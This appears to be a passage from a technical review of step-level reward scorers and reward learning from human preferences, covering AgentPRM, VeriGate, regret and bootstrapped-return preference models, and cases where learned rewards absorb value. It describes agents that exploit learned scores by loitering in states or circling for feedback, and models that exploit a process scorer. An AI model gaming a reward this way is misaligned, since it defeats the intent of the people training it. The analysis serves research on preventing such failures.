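Later work has extended step scores to language models that act in an environment. In *AgentPRM*, Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025) trained scorers for a simulated shopping website, a grid world and a text-based crafting game. They argue that a scorer should capture both an action's promise (its value) and its progress (the change in value since the previous action). Their example is an agent that must leave a web page to log in before it can post a comment. An accurate value estimate already covers this case, because logging in raises the chance of posting the comment.

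Their training method penalises the scorer for errors in the value and for errors in the change between neighbouring steps. If eₜ is the error at step t, the penalty is

½eₜ² + (eₜ − eₜ₋₁)²

A scorer that predicts values exactly has zero penalty under both terms, so the second term doesn't introduce a new quantity to predict. It penalizes errors in the differences between neighbouring steps, so a constant error along the whole path adds nothing to it.

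Xi and colleagues also replaced completions with bootstrapped targets. The completion method needed 1.5 to 2.8 times as many tokens. In the shopping task, a beam search that kept eight candidates and tried eight extensions of each succeeded 76.0 per cent of the time with their scorer and 54.5 per cent with a scorer that learned values by assigning each episode's result to all its steps. The two scorers learned from different targets, so the whole difference can't be attributed to the progress term, although removing it did lower performance.

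The search ranks candidates by their latest score without adding earlier ones, so it avoids double counting. Xi and colleagues also trained agents with PPO in the grid world and the crafting game, and report steadier improvement than with other scorers. That experiment compares ways of training a scorer and does not test whether summing the scores causes harm.

### Summing later scores on purpose

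*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) returns to summation but limits when it applies. It builds on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to a question and compares each answer's reward with the group average. If every answer is wrong, all the rewards are 0 and the comparison gives the model nothing to learn from.

VeriGate uses step scores only in these groups, and uses the ordinary success rewards when a group has both correct and wrong answers. When it uses step scores, it credits each step with its own score plus the scores of all later steps, then subtracts the average over all steps in the group and divides by the standard deviation. Agrawal and colleagues sum the scores because later steps provide evidence about whether an earlier step was useful. A step that looks good by itself may lead nowhere, and an uncertain one may prepare a good continuation.

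That reasoning suits scores that judge each step separately, but it suits forecasts less well because a forecast already accounts for the continuation. Math-Shepherd, one of the scorers in the experiments, produces forecasts because it learned from completion labels.

Agrawal and colleagues prove that adding a constant to all the summed scores for a question, or multiplying them all by a positive number, does not affect training. The result does not extend to adding a constant to each step score, because that changes the sum by an amount that depends on the number of steps left. For example, if every step scores 0.5, the scores for a wrong answer with two steps sum to 1, while those for a wrong answer with four steps sum to 2.

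| Answer | Summed scores, step by step | Credit after normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Two steps | 1.0, 0.5 | −0.16, −1.09 |
| Four steps | 2.0, 1.5, 1.0, 0.5 | 1.72, 0.78, −0.16, −1.09 |

The scorer rates the two answers as equal in quality, but training makes the opening of the longer answer more likely and the opening of the shorter one less likely. Normalisation therefore doesn't remove the reward for length. If the common score were 0, all the credits would be 0.

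The gate limits the damage because training uses the success reward whenever at least one sampled answer is correct. Agrawal and colleagues report average accuracy gains of about 20 per cent for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 12 per cent for a 7-billion-parameter one. They also report that the models exploit the scorer less than when its scores replace the success reward. The gate lets the step scores in more often when the questions are harder. Before training, the smaller model got every sampled answer wrong on 45.6 per cent of the questions in MATH and 82.9 per cent of those in DAPO-MATH, a harder set.

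## Evidence from human preferences and the rewards learned from them

In the training experiments, the designers decided how to pay the step scores. Value can also get into a reward through the people who judge an agent's behaviour. Designers often can't write down what people want, so they let a program learn the reward function from choices. In the usual method, which Paul Christiano and colleagues popularised in 2017, a person watches two short clips of behaviour and picks the better one. The learner then looks for rewards that make those choices likely. It assumes that people add up the rewards in each clip and tend to pick the higher sum:

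chance of picking clip A = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores give each clip a 50 per cent chance, and a lead of 2 points gives the better one 88 per cent.

Suppose a person sees an agent in cell 3 of the corridor step right in one clip and left in another. Both steps have a reward of 0, so someone who only added up rewards would pick at random. Someone who considers where the agent is heading compares 0.9 × 10 = 9 with 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29, and picks the step right about 85 per cent of the time. To fit these choices, the learner must give the step into cell 4 a reward 1.71 higher than the step into cell 2. The learned reward then includes a forecast of the 10 at the goal, even though the person judged sensibly and the code has no bug.

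Marklund and Van Roy (2024) point out in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* that Christiano and colleagues had already observed in their experiments that the learned reward functions reflected rewards the person expected later.

### Three ways to score a clip

Researchers have proposed two alternatives to the summed-reward model. Without discounting, and when the outcomes of actions aren't random, the three scores for a clip from state s₀ to state s_T are as follows.

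| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Summed reward | Rewards in the clip |
| Bootstrapped return | Rewards in the clip + V(s_T) |
| Regret | Rewards in the clip + V*(s_T) − V*(s₀) |

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) proposed the regret model in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. Regret measures how far a clip's actions fall short of the best ones, and the model predicts that people prefer the clip with less regret. The score in the table is negative regret, which equals the sum of the advantages along the clip. In one of their examples, the first clip shows a car driving towards a brick wall it hasn't hit yet, and the second shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. The first has the higher summed reward because only the second contains any damage. The regret model favours the second, in which the car starts in danger and ends in safety.

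Marklund and Van Roy proposed the bootstrapped return, in which the value V is the person's own forecast, which may be wrong. In their example, an agent must reach a treasure on a grid and receives a reward of −1 for each step. Clip A takes one step and clip B takes two, so A has the higher summed reward. A person who thinks A leads to a dead end will still choose B. A person who believes the grid wraps around, so that leaving on the left brings the agent back on the right, will choose A.

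The bootstrapped return and regret differ only in the value of the starting state, which cancels out unless the two clips start in different places. The table shows scores for single steps in the corridor, with γ = 0.9 and correct forecasts.

| Clip | Summed reward | Bootstrapped return | Regret score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step right from cell 1 | 0 | 7.29 | 0 |
| Step right from cell 3 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
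| Stay in cell 4 | 0 | 9 | −1 |
| Leave cell 4 for the goal | 10 | 10 | 0 |

A learner that mistakes these scores for rewards will reward the agent with the scores in the relevant column. The agent then stays in cell 4 if the scores are bootstrapped returns, but leaves if they are based on regret. The first result matches what happened with r + γV*(s') as the reward, and the second matches shaping with V*. So whether the learner's mistake ruins the agent's behaviour can depend on whether people allow for how good the starting position was.

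### What people chose in a delivery game

Knox and colleagues compared the summed-reward and regret models on choices by people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants learned to drive a delivery van around a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars in the game, hitting a sheep cost 50, and either ended the episode. Each move cost 1 or 2 dollars depending on the road surface. Coins earned a small amount, and roadblocks cost a small amount. Each participant then judged 40 to 50 pairs of clips.

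The study began with 143 people. Knox and colleagues removed 58 for low scores on a comprehension test and 35 for preferring a clip in which the van hit a sheep to one in which it didn't. The remaining 50 people supplied 1,812 choices. The table gives each model's average loss (lower is better) on choices held back from fitting. The last column converts the loss into the probability that the model typically gave to the person's choice.

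| Model | Loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.69 | 50% |
| Summed reward | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

Regret fits better, but neither model predicts individual choices well. A second test gives more direct evidence that people take value into account. Knox and colleagues compared pairs of clips with the same difference in summed reward and found that people tended to favour the clip in which the van's position improved more, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3. Summed reward can't explain this pattern, because that difference was constant within each comparison.

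The size of the gap between the models is less certain. The researchers deliberately included many pairs on which the two models disagree, so the gap might be smaller for clips chosen at random. The game also had no element of chance, so the experiment couldn't test whether people ignore luck when they judge a decision. Regret depends on the decision and not on luck, so by that measure buying a winning lottery ticket is as bad as buying a losing one.

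Knox and colleagues also trained reward functions on the choices and computed the best driving policy for each. With training sets of about 18 to 90 choices, the regret model produced near-optimal driving more often than the summed-reward model. With about 180 or more, both models always did. The summed-reward model's success depended on a second batch of pairs, which the researchers had collected solely to improve its results. Without that batch, its policy did worse than random driving.

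The good results with larger training sets don't show that it is harmless for choices to reflect value. The learned reward was a weighted sum of only six features, so it could hardly reward a cell for being near the destination. A neural network that can give every cell its own reward could make this mistake much more easily.

An appendix compares regret with the bootstrapped return, using V* as the forecast. Reward learning with regret did as well or better. This is some evidence that regret is at least as useful for learning rewards, but it doesn't settle how people judge clips when their forecasts are wrong.

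### How choices between single steps turn value into reward

If people do judge by the bootstrapped return, Marklund and colleagues can say exactly what a summed-reward learner recovers from single steps. In their theorem, the learner assigns a reward to each state and sees unlimited choices between pairs of steps. Both steps in a pair start in the same state s₀, but they can end in different states, x and y. The person's scores are r(s₀) + V(x) and r(s₀) + V(y), so the difference is

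V(x) − V(y)

The learner scores each clip by adding its estimated rewards r̂ for the clip's two states. The scores r̂(s₀) + r̂(x) and r̂(s₀) + r̂(y) differ by r̂(x) − r̂(y), and the best fit makes this difference equal to V(x) − V(y) for every pair. If the pairs connect all the states, directly or indirectly, r̂ must equal V plus the same constant in every state. The true reward of the starting state cancels out of every choice, so the data contain information about rewards only through V.

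The damage is easy to calculate in the three-state example. The agent leaves the common state with probability ε per attempt and must pass through the instrumental state to reach the terminal goal, which gives a reward of M.

The task never ends and has no discounting, so the total reward could be infinite. Marklund and colleagues therefore use the relative value, which sums the rewards after subtracting the best policy's average reward from each step. For ε = 0.01 and M = 100, that average is about 0.97. Being in the instrumental state saves an average wait of 100 steps, so its relative value is about 97 higher than that of the common state.

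| State | True reward | Share of time if always moving | Learned reward (V*, with common state set to 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | 98% | 0 |
| Instrumental | −1 | 1% | 97.1 |
| Terminal goal | 100 | 1% | 99.0 |

The learned reward correctly ranks the terminal goal highest, but the instrumental state is only 2 points behind. An agent that always moves averages 1.9 per step in learned reward, while one that stays in the instrumental state gets 97.1. An agent that maximizes learned reward therefore stays there, which is the worst policy in true reward.

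This result doesn't need a huge prize. Marklund and colleagues prove that the agent ends up with the worst policy whenever

M > (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²)

For ε = 0.01 the limit is about 1.01. The goal is worth pursuing only if M is above 1, so in this example the learned reward starts to produce the worst policy when M is only about 0.01 above that threshold.

### How little value is enough

A learned reward may contain only some value. With the scale and shift written out, a learned reward r̂ has a degree of conflation β if

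c × r̂ + k = (1 − β)r + βV*

for some positive number c and some constant k. A β of 1 means that the learned reward is the value, apart from scale and a constant shift. The definition also requires that r and V* aren't already the same apart from scale and shift.

The proof that any fixed β above zero can produce the worst policy uses M above 9/β² and ε below β/3. For a β of 10 per cent, that means M above 900 and ε below about 0.033. These limits are sufficient but stricter than necessary. Comparing the two average learned rewards gives the exact point at which staying in the instrumental state beats moving on.

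| M | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | β above 22% | 11% | 10% |
| 100 | 12% | 2.0% | 1.1% |
| 10,000 | 11% | 1.0% | 0.11% |

Raising M alone lowers the threshold only to about ε, and lowering ε alone lowers it only to about 1/M. So a very small amount of value is dangerous only when the goal is both highly rewarding and hard to revisit.

Marklund and colleagues say their definition is probably too restrictive for real systems, where a learned reward is unlikely to be an exact blend of r and V*. Their theorem about single steps also doesn't cover most practical data, which uses longer clips. With longer clips, the learner recovers some mixture of reward and value that they don't derive. A longer clip contains more actual rewards but only one final forecast, so the share of value may be smaller. However, their theorem on small β shows that a smaller share isn't always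 safe.

Their evidence from trained agents comes from the Atari study by Ibarz and colleagues. In a video of the agent playing *Montezuma's Revenge*, the learned reward is high as the agent climbs the ladder, which supports their reading that this reward contains value. They do not attribute every such failure to confusing reward with value. In *Private Eye*, an agent moves back and forth under a window and sometimes jumps at a suspect without catching him. They attribute the jumps to a reward for nearly catching the suspect, which is a separate error.

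They also describe a hypothetical AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder. In treatment, patients practice resisting a compulsion for a minute, then for longer. If the system learned from therapists' choices between transcripts, it might reward each short success. Because a cured patient leaves and the reward stops, the system could collect more reward by repeating the one-minute exercise indefinitely. The case has the same structure as the three-state example, but nobody has reported it happening.

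### The advantage mistaken for reward

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) examines a milder version of the problem, in which people choose by regret but the learner models them as adding up rewards. The regret score is a sum of advantages, so the learner estimates the advantage A* and treats it as the reward.

If the estimate is exact, the best policies stay the same for any discount factor, because the agent receives the same average reward as it would under reward shaping with V* as the potential. No policy can earn a total reward above 0, and a policy earns 0 only if it always takes a best action.

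A learned advantage is rarely exact, and one error is built into the method. If two clips have the same length, adding a constant to every step's score changes both sums equally and leaves the predicted choices unchanged, so the data can't determine the constant. The constant doesn't affect which action scores highest in a state, but it can change what an agent does when it adds up the scores over time.

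In cell 4 of the corridor, the correct advantages are 0 for leaving and −1 for staying. Suppose the learner's scores are all 1.5 too high, so leaving scores 1.5 and staying scores 0.5. An agent that picks the highest score leaves. An agent that treats the scores as rewards stays, because collecting 0.5 per step forever is worth 5 at γ = 0.9. If the scores are instead all 5 too low, the same agent does better by ending the episode quickly. With the trapdoor beside cell 1, falling in gives a discounted total of −12.3 and walking to the goal gives −17.2, so the agent chooses the trapdoor.

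Knox and colleagues predicted this pattern from loops, which are paths that return to their starting state. In a task without discounting, an agent never finishes if some loop has a positive total reward, because it can repeat that loop forever. If every loop has a negative total, the agent always finishes. The researchers tested the prediction in 90 small grid worlds, using choices that a program generated from the regret model. Across 1,080 training runs, they compared using the learned scores as rewards with picking the highest-scoring action. Performance differed in 75 runs, and the loop rule correctly predicted which method would do better in 73 of them. In the other two, both methods were close to optimal.

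So the mistake made no difference in about 93 per cent of runs, and it sometimes helped in the rest. For instance, if the correct behaviour is to continue for ever, a bias against finishing can correct other errors. In 100 grid worlds, Q-learning also needed less experience to train on the learned scores than on the true reward. These experiments test what a planner does with regret-based choices, but they can't show how often people choose that way, because no people took part.

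Designers can reduce the bias by extending clips past the end of an episode with steps that have zero reward, which gives the learner a fixed reference point for its scores. In the experiments, this moved the best score in each state closer to 0, but not all the way. Subtracting the best score in each state brings it to 0, and doing so removed every difference between the two methods in a test on 90 grid worlds. Knox and colleagues still advise against this subtraction, because it can change the best policy if people judged by summed reward.

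Their argument may also explain why learning from human choices has worked well for chatbots. In the systems they discuss, a person compares whole responses to a prompt, and training favors responses with high scores, ignoring scores from later turns. With this discount factor of 0 between turns, rewards and advantages lead to the same choice. Action values do too, because the value of the conversation so far is the same for every possible response. Each response's score is also counted only once, whereas a process reward model's scores are summed. The confusion would matter if designers used the same scores to plan over several turns.

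### Agents that circle for approval

Loops in which the feedback added up to a positive total had appeared earlier in agents that people trained directly. In 2012, W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone reported experiments in which people gave agents positive or negative feedback as the agents tried to reach a goal. People tended to give more positive feedback than negative. An agent that gave enough weight to later feedback could then gain more by going in circles than by reaching the goal, which would end the feedback. Knox and Stone called this the problem of positive circuits, and found that agents in such tasks had to discount future feedback heavily to perform well.

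These agents show that human feedback can produce loitering, but not that the cause was people giving value as feedback. Someone who says "good" after most moves just to be polite creates the same positive circuits as someone who reports how promising the agent's position is. Heavy discounting helps in both cases because it makes the agent ignore most of the extra feedback it could collect by loitering.

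Mark Ho and colleagues came closer to separating reward from value in 2015. As Marklund and colleagues describe the study, people's feedback often reflected an action's advantage, meaning how good it was compared with the best one available, rather than its immediate reward. An agent that treated this feedback as reward could have an incentive to remain in states that the task itself didn't reward. This can happen if people give positive feedback for good actions whose advantage is 0. Exact advantages can't create this incentive because their total is at most 0.

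### Learning reward and value as separate functions

Marklund and Van Roy propose to correct the learner's assumption directly. Their learner fits two functions to the choices, a reward r and a forecast V, and the agent then uses only r. This can work if the clips have different lengths. A clip of a single state s' scores V(s'), and a clip of one step into s' scores r + V(s'), so the difference is r, whatever the person believes about the future. In the corridor without discounting, stepping from cell 3 into cell 4 scores the same as being in cell 4, so that step has no reward. Stepping from cell 4 into the goal scores 10 more than being at the goal, so that step has a reward of 10.

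They prove a general version under two assumptions. The first is that some reward function describes what the person wants from endless futures. The second is that the person judges each clip by imagining how it would continue, always with the same beliefs about how the agent acts and how the world responds. Those beliefs can be false, but they must imply that the starting point doesn't affect how often the agent visits each state in the long run. Under these assumptions, if a reward and a forecast together explain all the person's choices between clips, that reward also describes what the person wants.

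Suppose the treasure grid doesn't wrap around, but the person thinks it does and chooses the clip that goes left. A learner that uses the regret model and the true layout interprets this choice as if the person also knew the true layout, so it infers a large reward on the left. The two-function learner can represent the person's mistake in V and keep the reward at the treasure. It also works if people judge only by summed reward, since it can then set V to 0 everywhere.

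The theorem shows what a learner could recover from people who judge in this way, but not how closely real people fit this description. The result also depends on which comparisons the designer collects. If every pair consists of single steps from the same state, and rewards are assigned to states, r(s₀) cancels for this learner just as it did for the summed-reward learner, so fitting two functions to those choices would still leave the reward undetermined.
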